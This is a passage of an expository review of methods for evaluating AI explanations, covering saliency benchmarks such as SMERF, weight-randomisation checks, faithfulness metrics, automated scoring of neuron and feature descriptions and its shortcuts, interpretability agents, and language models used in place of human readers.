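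Both depend on the model having learned to use the planted feature. A model can often reach high accuracy without it, or with only part of it. For example, a network might tell squares from circles by detecting a single corner. A heatmap of that corner would then be correct but score badly. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) finds this weakness in several earlier tests for tabular data, which define the right answer independently of the model. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids it by pairing each of its synthetic tabular datasets with a handcrafted model of perfect accuracy, so the tester knows how the model works as well as how the data was generated. But handcrafted models are much simpler than the ones people want explained.

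### SMERF

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) presents SMERF, a benchmark that trains an ordinary image network and then checks which rule it learned. The images are 64 pixels square, with a black background and up to three white objects in random places: a letter, a large box and a small box. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, so there are 12 types of image. Seven rules decide the labels.

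| Rule | What decides the label |
|---|---|
| Simple 1 | Whether the large box is present |
| Simple 2 | Whether the letter is A or B |
| Complex 1 | Whether both boxes are present |
| Complex 2 | The large box if the small box is present, otherwise the letter |
| Complex 3 | The small box if the large box is present, otherwise the letter |
| Complex 4 | The letter if the small box is present, otherwise the large box |
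| Complex 5 | The letter if the large box is present, otherwise the small box |

After training, Kim and colleagues tested the network on new images of every type the rule covers. Some types differ by only one object, so near-perfect accuracy on all of them is good evidence that the network follows the intended rule. Such accuracy rules out most of the shortcuts that spoil other planted-answer tests, though it doesn't show which pixels of a box the network uses.

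They then ran ten leading attribution methods. A method succeeded on a type of image if more than half of its attribution fell on the objects that mattered. Under the two simple rules, most methods met this threshold on average. Four did not, including the plain gradient, which scores each pixel by how sensitive the output is to a small change in it. Even the better methods put less of their attribution on the relevant objects when an irrelevant object appeared, although the rule had not changed.

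Every method did worse under the complex rules. The strongest ones only just reached the halfway mark on average, and with one exception, no method succeeded on all the image types for any complex rule. Many put more weight on irrelevant objects than on relevant ones. Integrated Gradients, one of the best methods in the study, highlighted essentially every object no matter which rule the network had learned, so a user could not have inferred the rule from its heatmaps. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in two larger networks, and scores fell further when they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums.

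Some of these failures may be due to a limitation of all heatmaps, which can't highlight an object that isn't there. Under the third complex rule, an image with a large box but no small box gets the label 0 because the small box is missing, yet the benchmark counts the large box as the right answer. This limitation doesn't explain why some methods highlighted a letter the network was ignoring.

### Scrambling the model

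A much cheaper check asks only whether the attribution depends on the model at all. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes the version that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018:

1. Compute heatmaps for a trained model.
2. Replace the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones, or shuffle them, one layer at a time.
3. Compute the heatmaps again for the same images.
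4. Measure how similar the two sets are, for example by the correlation between their pixel rankings.

Randomizing a model's weights removes what it learned, so its heatmaps should then look very different. If they don't, the attribution method is mostly reproducing the input image. A second test compares heatmaps from the trained model with those from a model trained on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, produced heatmaps that were largely independent of both the weights and the training data.

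Some methods still fail this check. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network, and the heatmaps from the SplitLRP method barely changed. The similarity between the heatmaps before and after was about 0.99 on one measure and 1.00 on another, compared with between 0.19 and 0.42 for plain gradients. The earlier layers kept their trained weights, so the SplitLRP heatmaps may still have reflected those weights.

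Passing the original check is much weaker evidence for a method than failing is against it. Plain gradients passed, yet they were among the four methods that did badly on SMERF's simple rules. Gevaert and colleagues also found that results on this check vary between datasets, so a method that passes on one may fail on another.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding version in which they changed what the model had learned. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of photographs. In the first set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats carried one. The third had no watermarks.

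The first group of networks learned the shortcut. They scored 0.92 on images like their training data but 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the answer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The second group showed no such drop. An attribution method that reveals what a model has learned should therefore have highlighted the watermark much more strongly for the first group than for the second.

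None of the five methods did. In all three groups, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was there, and about the average when it wasn't. The presence of a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in this score, depending on the method. Whether the network had trained on informative or uninformative watermarks explained 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced similar pictures.

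Not every highlighted watermark was necessarily an error, because a network may need to detect an uninformative watermark to ignore it. The networks trained without watermarks also did slightly worse when half the test images had one (0.87 against 0.90), so the watermark was affecting them. Clark and colleagues also ignored the sign of the attributions, which separates evidence for an answer from evidence against it. Still, finding shortcuts is one of the main reasons people use heatmaps, and these heatmaps barely differed between networks that relied on the shortcut and networks that didn't. An earlier, much-cited success, in which a heatmap showed that a classifier relied on a photographer's watermark, now looks like weaker evidence for the method.

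### What the tests can establish

Automated tests are best at refuting an explanation. If an attribution identifies two words as the ones the output depended on, but deleting them in several sensible ways leaves the output unchanged, that is strong evidence against the attribution. The main other possibility is that the remaining words were enough to produce the same output, which a researcher can check by deleting those too. Failing the weight test is more serious, because it counts against the method and not just one heatmap.

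The tests can also rank methods for a particular model, dataset, measure and way of removing features. Gevaert and colleagues used eight datasets and found that results on one did not necessarily hold for another. They recommend repeating the comparison for each use.

A program can test thousands of inputs, so researchers can report the worst cases as well as the average. This is how Kim and colleagues found image types on which every method failed.

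In practice, these tests can be hard to repeat. The *User guidelines* for Quantus, a widely used library of these measures, warn that its versions may differ from the originals because papers often omit the code, the settings or even the formula. They also recommend scoring a random explanation as a control, which would have exposed the problem Zheng and colleagues found.

A high score is weaker evidence when the method was built to achieve it. Møller and colleagues trained an attribution method directly to maximise the area under the insertion curve. This is reasonable if that area is what someone wants, but the insertion score is then no longer an independent test of the method. The good results they report on several other measures, including the weight test, are more informative.

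A test can also overlap with the method it evaluates in less obvious ways. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a test of whether attributions add up to the total change in the output, which some methods pass because their formulas guarantee it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method that scores words by zeroing them should in theory score highest on a removal test, since the two perform nearly the same operation. The researchers counted how often the model's answer flipped instead of how far its probability moved, which may reduce this advantage.

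### Why the measures disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from settings that papers often treat as details. Gevaert and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores depended heavily on whether deleted pixels were replaced with black or random noise, and on whether deletion began with the most or the least important pixels. The replacement matters because, for example, turning pixels black removes very little from a photograph of a black cat.

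Scores also depend on the model, even when the attribution is perfect. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two models that each add up four features:

- Model 1 = 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.1c + 0.4d
- Model 2 = 0.1b + 0.7c + 0.2d

When every feature equals 1, both models output 1, and the correct attributions are the weights. Deleting features one at a time, largest weight first, produces cumulative drops in model 1's output of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. The average for model 2 is 0.90. Model 2 scores better only because it relies on fewer features.

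The same thing happens in real language models, where the best achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would therefore be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compared such scores across models.

They propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and input. This often changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within a model, so comparisons between methods on a single model are probably safe without rescaling. Finding the exact limits requires trying every possible order of deletion, so they use an approximate search, which took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens.

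Other disagreements would remain even with perfect settings. Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four features to show this. With all four present, the model gives its answer a probability of 1. Removing one feature at a time lowers this by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The table gives the scores of three attributions for this model, with its output scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
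|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Each attribution scores better on one measure, and both measurements are correct. A's scores are exactly the drops in probability from removing each of the four features on its own, so it predicts those drops perfectly. But feature 1 affects the probability mainly in combination with the other features, and keeping only features 1 and 2 gives a probability of just 0.05.

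Attempts to identify the most trustworthy measures have given discouraging results. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested four measures on decision trees, using explanations taken directly from the trees' readable rules. All four measures should have returned a perfect score, but the best was 30% off. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current measures are too unreliable for real use.

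That seems slightly too strong. The trees show which pixels they used, but the researchers had to choose a formula for how much each one mattered, and the disagreement with the measures may partly reflect that choice. Edin and colleagues' example also shows that a correct attribution need not reach the top of the scale. Existing measures are harder to defend against a finding reported in the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), that a deliberately absurd attribution called Fake-CAM can beat leading methods on them.

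*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses a less demanding standard. It takes pairs of explanations, one known to be more faithful than the other, and counts how often a measure gives the better one the higher score. A measure only has to rank the two correctly, which is all that most comparisons of methods need. To extend this test from attributions to written explanations, the researchers edit the model so that they know which explanation is right.

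Shanklin and colleagues think that much of the disagreement is about what an attribution means. A bare heatmap could mean three different things: that the output depends on these features, that these features are enough, or that the output will change by these amounts. On this view, users have to settle what the explanation means before choosing a measure to test it.

They apply this to credit refusals in the United States, where a lender must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting those reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, switching factors such as credit history from one to the other in every possible order, and reporting the factors with the largest average effect on the score. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to ranking the possible notices by a particular removal test. They find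 that the legal setting supports some of the choices in that test but does not settle others.

The notices have two purposes that could favour different tests. They are meant to discourage discrimination, which requires the lender to disclose what the decision actually depended on. They are also meant to show applicants where they fell short, and for that purpose the changes that would have been enough to get the loan may matter more.

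## Automated scores for descriptions of neurons and circuits

An input attribution explains one output, while a description of a neuron applies to every input that activates it, so a test can only sample the cases the description covers. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that represents the model's internal activity as a much longer list of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. A description of a circuit covers what each of its parts contributes to a task.

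A single sparse autoencoder can produce more than a hundred thousand features, so language models usually write the descriptions and score them too.

### Simulation

The usual scoring method comes from the OpenAI project that described every neuron in GPT-2. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied a version of it to learned features:

1. Record how active the feature is on each token in 50,000 short fragments of web text, and rescale the values to run from 0 to 10.
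2. Show GPT-4 five of the fragments with the strongest activity and ask it to describe what the feature responds to.
3. Give the description to another language model, along with ten new fragments, and ask it to predict the activity on every token. Five of the ten contain strong activity and five are random.
4. Correlate the predictions with the true activity.

If a is the true activity on a token, p is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages over all the tokens, then

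simulation score = sum of (a − ā)(p − p̄) ÷ √[sum of (a − ā)² × sum of (p − p̄)²]

Here a language model predicts the activity of one part of a model, though researchers also use language models to predict a model's final outputs. A perfect prediction scores 1 and an uninformative one scores about 0.

OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, while the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly.

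A description's score depends heavily on the test text. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Suppose the test text has 20 tokens, four of them are "stop", and the feature is fully active on two of those and inactive on the rest of the text. The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad and scores 0.67. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, and if it matches one of the two active cases, it scores 0.69. But if the two uses of "stop" that don't activate the feature were replaced with other words, the broad description would score a perfect 1.

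Near misses like these rarely turn up in five random fragments. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The five strongly activating fragments all contain "2000", so they can't expose the mistake. If one fragment in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%, so the wrong description would almost always get a perfect score.

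Huang and colleagues then audited 300 of the GPT-2 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They had a language model list words and phrases that fit each description, put these into sentences, and checked whether they activated the neuron. They also collected text that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered it. On average, 64% of the phrases that fit a description activated the neuron (precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of the cases in which the neuron was active (recall). One neuron described as "days of the week" did not activate on "Thursday".

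Within this group, the original scores had almost no correlation with the audit results (−0.1). The error rates are a more serious finding than this low correlation, because all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a measure can separate good descriptions from terrible ones without ranking the good ones correctly.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested whether scoring methods detect descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. In one example, a neuron responds to pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" has perfect recall because it covers every image that activates the neuron, while "dog" has perfect precision because every dog activates it. Neither measure alone can identify "pet" as the best description. Crowd ratings have the same weakness when people see only the inputs that activate a neuron most,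 which is the usual practice according to *Beyond Top Activations*.

To test this more generally, Oikarinen and colleagues started with the correct label for each input, then either deleted half of the positive labels or added false ones. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures they tried passed. Ordinary correlation was one of them, but it failed when computed on the usual mix of strongly activating and random inputs. The formula for simulation is therefore reasonable, and most of the problem comes from how the inputs are sampled.

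### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is slow and expensive because it needs a prediction for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced cheaper tests that need only a yes-or-no answer for each passage. In detection, a language model reads the description and a passage and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the language model judges whether they fit the description.

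Researchers often report the result as balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active passages answered "yes" + share of inactive passages answered "no")

Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Balancing matters because there are often more passages of one kind than the other. With 20 active passages and five inactive ones, answering "yes" every time would be right 80% of the time but still have a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

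Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with an open language model would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing, and either $3,600 or $18,700 by simulation, depending on the form used. They recommend using several tests because each misses something. For example, a description that names the right words but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing but worse on detection.

A score for an individual feature is also much less stable than an average over many features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored features in two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features, so 1 would mean that every feature kept its score. When they drew a new random set of activating examples, reliability was about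 zero for simulation and no higher than 0.18 for detection. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw did not consistently overlap with the ten highest-scoring on the next, although the average scores hardly changed.

Fuzzing had a different problem, in that its scores were unstable when a description was reworded without changing its meaning. Their reliability under rewording was 0.24 in one model and 0.27 in the other, compared with 0.86 and 0.93 for simulation scores. A test this sensitive to wording is a poor basis for choosing between two descriptions of the same feature, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against using fuzzing alone.

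### Scores that need no description

A more basic check is whether the items can be answered without any description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their descriptions. For 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 features, the language models that had read the descriptions averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.838, while a one-line rule that ignored both the description and the text reached 0.979.

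Answering "yes" when the ninth token has a mark, and "no" otherwise, gets nearly every item right because of how the software prepares the passages. It cuts each active passage to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activity, which puts that point on the ninth token in 91% of cases. It then marks every token with at least 0.3 of the maximum activity, so the ninth token nearly always gets a mark. Inactive passages have no activity to mark, so the software picks positions at random. But it restarts its random number generator from the same seed each time, so it keeps picking the same positions, which almost never include the ninth.

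The number of marks also reveals whether a passage is active. Inactive passages have 3.6 marks on average and active ones have 1.9. This is because the software counts every active token when deciding how many marks to put on an inactive passage, but marks only the more strongly active tokens on an active passage. A rule based on this count alone reached 0.969.

The ninth-token rule's score is uncertain because Neuronpedia did not store the marks. Chen reconstructed them from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. If the positions on the inactive passages had really been random, the rule would have scored 0.880 and would no longer have clearly beaten the language models. The count rule doesn't depend on those positions, since the number of marks follows from the stored activity, so it is the safer basis for concluding that these items can be answered without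 a description.

Other software has similar faults. The current version of delphi, the tool that Paulo and colleagues released, no longer centres the passages by default, but it always marks the same position in inactive ones. A rule based on that position scored 0.978 on items that Chen built with delphi's code. In OpenAI's simulation data, the five most strongly activating passages come first in each file. Predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else scored 0.227 on 400 neurons, while GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions scored 0.160. Chen thought of this rule after looking at the data. GPT-4 could not have exploited the order of the passages because it never saw it.

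It is less clear whether the language models that did the fuzzing used the cues. In a smaller set of 50 features, the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer on only 16 items for each of three scorers. The scorers mostly got these items right, which is mild evidence that they were reading the descriptions. But they also tended to be more accurate on features where the count rule was more accurate. This could mean that they used the number of marks, or that some features are easier.

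Chen also tested whether the cropping changes which features look best described. The test ran simulation on 49 features with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. Each feature was scored on the cropped passages and again on ordinary web text, where the strongest activity could fall anywhere. The average score was 0.478 on the cropped passages and 0.331 on the ordinary text, though the two sets also differed in length and composition. Scores on the cropped passages had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the success of a centre-token rule and 0.73 with scores on the ordinary text. If the cropping had determined the ranking, the first correlation should have been higher than the second, so the study did not show that cropping reorders features.

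Chen's test did not show that the order is unaffected by cropping either. When Chen tried it on invented rankings, it detected no problem until cropping had a weight of at least 0.6 in the scores, so it could have missed a moderate amount of reordering. For now, we can learn little about a description from the level of its stored fuzzing score, but nobody has shown that the published rankings are wrong.

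Chen's remedy is to report two controls with every score. One is an explanation-free baseline, here the best score any simple rule can reach on the same items without the description. The other is a shuffled description, where the scorer gets the description of a different feature. The baseline measures how much the items themselves reveal about the answers, even if the scorer didn't use that information. The shuffled description shows whether this scorer's success depended on having the right text. The baseline is still needed when the shuffled score is near chance, because a high baseline means a different scorer could reach the same level by a shortcut.

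On the ordinary web text, the best position-based rule scored 0.015. Jev scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The open model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.194 and 0.019 respectively. These correlations are modest, but they are much better evidence about the descriptions than the score of 0.838 on the stored fuzzing items.

Better items would remove the shortcuts altogether. Let D be the total variation distance between the marks on active and inactive passages, a standard measure that is 0 when the two follow the same pattern and 1 when they never overlap. Chen shows that for any rule based only on the marks,

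balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + D)

Copying the marks for each inactive passage from a randomly chosen active passage of the same length would make D equal 0, and no such rule could beat guessing on average. Chen derived this fix but has not yet built a test set with it.

### Experts' descriptions as an answer key

Circuits are harder to score, because a circuit's description assigns different jobs to many parts and there is no single activity to predict. One alternative is to check whether an automated system reaches the same conclusions as human researchers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tried this on six published circuit analyses.

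In the best-known task, GPT-2 has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The original researchers identified the attention heads involved (parts of the model that move information between positions in the text) and sorted them into groups, such as "name movers", which copy the correct name to the end.

Haklay and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the list of parts in each circuit and 20 example prompts, but not the experts' descriptions. The agent proposed hypotheses about each part, ran experiments to test them, and wrote a description. Claude then grouped parts with similar functions. Another language model, GPT-5, compared the descriptions with the experts' and chose the closest match. The agent did fairly well but rarely matched the experts completely. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of experimental results and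 wrote its answer in a single step, did about as well.

That tie already suggests a problem with the test. The agent had designed its own follow-up experiments, including prompts unlike the ones it started with, which the simpler system could not do. Either these experiments were of little use or comparing final answers couldn't measure their value.

An agent could also match the published explanation by remembering it. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed specific heads and their published roles. GPT-5 also showed signs of knowing the circuit. Claude's knowledge was not obvious from the agent's work, because it never mentioned recognising the task and mostly used different terms from the original paper. On another task, Claude did not report knowing the published work but still guessed a similar mechanism.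 Researchers have documented only a small number of circuits, and the same few mechanisms recur, which makes guessing easier.

To test how much the experimental results mattered, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results for the Mary and John task with scrambled ones. Accuracy hardly changed at moderate levels of noise, then fell sharply once the scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture. Memory alone can't explain the fall, but the stable accuracy before it could mean either that Claude was relying on memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

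The expert labels used for scoring can also be wrong. In another model, Pythia-160M, earlier researchers had labelled one head a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of general text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may still be a fair summary of what the head does in the one task it was based on, but it is a poor general description, and a system that said so would lose marks for disagreeing with the experts. The team also found reasons to doubt the labels of several heads in a task that involves tracking which object is in which box.

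Expert descriptions are therefore useful for finding disagreements worth investigating, but agreement with them does not measure faithfulness. A fairer test would use unpublished circuits and settle each disagreement by experiment, though it would save much less labour.

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their learned weights should barely change the model's output. They swap the weights that determine where each head looks, and separately the weights that determine what it passes on. After each swap, they measure how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved, and the average of the two is the distance between the heads. A good grouping puts heads with small distances together. The silhouette score summarises this:

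silhouette of a head = (b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

Here, a is the head's average distance to the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the silhouette is 0.6. A negative value means the head would fit better in that other group.

They reported results for five of the six tasks. Random groupings had average silhouette scores between −0.28 and −0.18, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. In four tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the experts', but in the Pythia task the two measures were almost unrelated.

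The measure seems to detect some real structure. But even the experts' groupings scored close to zero on one task, which could mean that the grouping is loose or that swapping weights is a crude test of shared function. Two heads in different layers might do the same job and still not be interchangeable, because each receives its information in a different form. More importantly, the measure never uses the descriptions. If the agent grouped the name movers correctly but described them as detecting punctuation, the silhouette score would be the same. The score can therefore support the claim that certain heads belong together, but a separate test is needed for what they do.

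### Activity, effects and readers

When the baseline score without an explanation is low, a high simulation or detection score is good evidence that a description predicts where a part of the model is active, at least on text like the test text. It is not evidence that the part affects the model's output as the description suggests.

Huang and colleagues tested this by copying neuron activity from one prompt to another. If a neuron represents the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving it the value it has in "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They chose neurons whose descriptions mentioned the relevant concept, starting with the highest scores. On most tasks, changing these neurons had about as much effect as changing randomly chosen ones, and the team found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough. Neurons chosen because their measured activity tracked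 the concept had much stronger effects, so the weak results are partly due to the descriptions.

Some features are active in one kind of context but promote a different kind of content in the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that responds to competitive business and finance and makes the model more likely to write about war. The two topics together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A description based only on the text that activates the feature would omit the connection to war.

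They tested this second half by turning up a feature while the model wrote, then asking a language model to use the feature's description to pick the resulting text from three sets. For one group of features in the model Gemma-2, descriptions based on activating text led to the right choice 49% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Descriptions based on the words the feature promotes reached 56.5%, but they did worse than those based on activating text on tests of what activates a feature. Combining both kinds of information generally worked best.

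A low score is ambiguous for the same reason. Paulo and colleagues found that features with low fuzzing scores tended, if anything, to have slightly easier-to-describe effects on the output. *DECODE* (2026) adds that a low score may mean that the feature has no coherent pattern or that the language model described a coherent pattern badly, and the score alone doesn't show which.

High scores can also hide gaps in coverage. Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions written from a feature's strongest examples with ones written from a wider sample. Those based on the strongest examples were more concise and better at ruling out inactive text, but they missed more cases where the feature was weakly active. A test that uses only the strongest examples would not detect those misses. OpenAI also warns that even its high-scoring descriptions may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe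 a correlation rather than the mechanism behind it.

In all these tests the reader is a language model, so they don't show whether a description helps a person. Huang and colleagues found that more than 30% of the GPT-2 descriptions contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". A person may read such wording differently from the scoring model, as with the label "doctor" in the translation example, and so predict the neuron's activity badly from a description with an excellent score.

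## Language models in place of human users

Language models score neuron descriptions because there are too many for people to read. Researchers now also use them to evaluate explanations meant for human readers. The model stands in for a person and either uses an explanation to predict what the explained model will do or rates how good the explanation seems. Such a study can collect thousands of responses without recruiting participants, but its results apply to people only if the stand-in responds to explanations much as people do.

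### Simulation without people

In automated simulatability, a language model called the simulator takes the prediction test in place of a person. The score is how much more accurate the simulator is with explanations than without them.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested what this gain measures. They started from ConSim, a protocol that Poché had published with other colleagues a year earlier, and applied it to classifiers that sort texts such as biographies by occupation or film reviews by sentiment. The simulator had to predict a classifier's labels for 20 new texts. It never saw explanations of those texts, only some of the following material beforehand:

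| Condition | 20 example texts with the classifier's labels | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | No | None |
| B2 | Yes | None |
| C1 | No | Concepts that count for or against each class |
| C2 | Yes | The same as C1 |
| C3 | Yes | The same as C1, plus the concepts behind each example's label |
| A | Yes | Word attributions for each example |
| R | Yes | A written reason for each example |

Every condition also included a description of the task and the names of the classes. A "concept" is a pattern in the classifier's internal activity, which the simulator receives as a list of words. The baseline without explanations is B1 for C1 and B2 for the rest.

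The classifier had labelled half of the texts correctly and half incorrectly, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5. But on several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 in condition B1, where they were given only the class names. To score 0.7, a simulator must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, even if it matches all of its correct labels (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4). Perhaps some texts, such as a surgeon's biography that reads like a general physician's, mislead both models.

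Explanations added little to the simulators' accuracy. For three of the four simulators, concept explanations generally raised accuracy by one to three percentage points. Written reasons made no reliable difference, and word attributions helped significantly with only one simulator. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse on average with every kind of explanation.

Poché and colleagues suspect that simulators mostly classify each text themselves and give their own label as the prediction. The evidence is clearest on a set of film reviews, where every simulator, given only the class names, identified the true sentiment more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier only about half the time. Telling the simulators to reproduce another classifier's output, even when they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores.

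The content of an explanation also made surprisingly little difference. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the class "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another gave only words that counted against it, such as "Professor" and "Faculty". Simulators averaged 0.712 with either method. Explanations helped most on comments whose emotions are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators guessed less well on their own.

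A small gain may therefore mean that the explanation was poor, or that the simulator did not use a good one because it already had an answer. Poché and colleagues' evidence favours the second reading but does not rule out the first. Their simulators were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and did not reason before answering. More capable models might make better use of the explanations.

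### Hidden labels and leakage

ConSim replaces the class names with labels such as "Class 1" to counter the shortcut. A simulator that recognises a surgeon's biography still has to work out which label stands for "surgeon".

Hiding the class names creates another shortcut, because an explanation can then raise the score just by revealing what the labels stand for. To show this, Poché and colleagues invented a baseline called classes-as-concepts, which explains each prediction by naming the predicted class. When the class names were visible, its average score did not differ significantly from the score with no explanation (a difference of 0.002). When they were hidden, its average score was 0.138 higher than with no explanation and 0.022 higher than that of the best real explanation method.

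The best real method scored about 0.116 above the baseline without explanations, a smaller gain than the simulator got from a simple key to the labels. Most or all of the method's gain could therefore have come from decoding the labels. Removing the class names from the explanations would not fully solve this problem, because "teeth" identifies the dentists almost as well as "dentist" does.

Poché and colleagues recommend including a leakage baseline of this kind whenever the labels are hidden. They also recommend testing on more of the classifier's errors and on new or difficult tasks that simulators can't solve from what they already know. They advise researchers to repeat the test enough times to get stable estimates, and to report effect sizes as well as statistical significance. They also advise using several simulators, reporting each one's results separately and favouring the more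 capable ones. Favouring capable simulators is sensible for detecting information in an explanation, but a more capable simulator may be a worse substitute for a lay reader, who knows less about the task.

### Different readers, different scores

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* shows how much the reader of an explanation matters. Hong and Roth collected yes-or-no answers and written explanations from three language models, then altered the questions in seven ways, such as changing "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?" Two other models, acting as judges, predicted the answers to the altered questions, first without the explanations and then with them.

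The weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gained about 0.30 in accuracy from the explanations on average, and the stronger judge, GPT-4.1, gained about 0.15. The stronger judge often predicted well without explanations, so it had less room to improve. Gains from studies with different judges therefore can't be compared directly.

These gains also look larger than they are, because a judge could decline to guess and Hong and Roth counted this as a wrong answer. Take the weaker judge reading GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, on follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written:

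| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions the judge attempted | 0.566 | 0.914 |
| Accuracy on those it attempted | 0.843 | 0.882 |
| Accuracy on all questions | 0.476 | 0.807 |

The explanations produced an overall gain of 0.331, mostly because the judge attempted more questions. If accuracy on attempted questions had stayed at 0.843, the rise in attempts would have produced a gain of about 0.295, nearly nine-tenths of the total. If the judge had flipped a coin whenever it declined to answer, its accuracy would have risen from about 0.69 to 0.85, a gain of only 0.16.

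Hong and Roth also gave 50 of the original questions, each with seven altered versions, to 28 student volunteers. The volunteers had to choose yes or no every time. Their accuracy rose from 0.614 without GPT-4's explanations to 0.634 with them. On 350 questions that is a difference of about seven answers, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

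The paper concludes that explanations help both people and language models to predict a model's behaviour. The evidence for people is weak, and it is worrying that their confidence rose when their accuracy barely changed. Some volunteers' comments show how an explanation could mislead them. One reasoned that because GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, it would judge police officers to be in danger, and so changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

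The judges were not close substitutes for the volunteers on individual questions either. The weaker judge gave the same answer as the volunteers about 60% of the time, both with and without explanations, compared with 50% expected by chance. The stronger judge matched them no better, averaging 57%. Agreement also varied with how the question had been altered. When the alteration added background facts and the readers had explanations, the weaker judge agreed with people 82% of the time and the stronger one 48%.

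An explanation can help one reader and mislead another. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained language models to explain their own unexpected behaviour. The explanations helped weak simulators predict the models' behaviour but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A study with only one simulator could have found either result, depending on how strong that simulator was.

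### Do self-explanations help with newer models?

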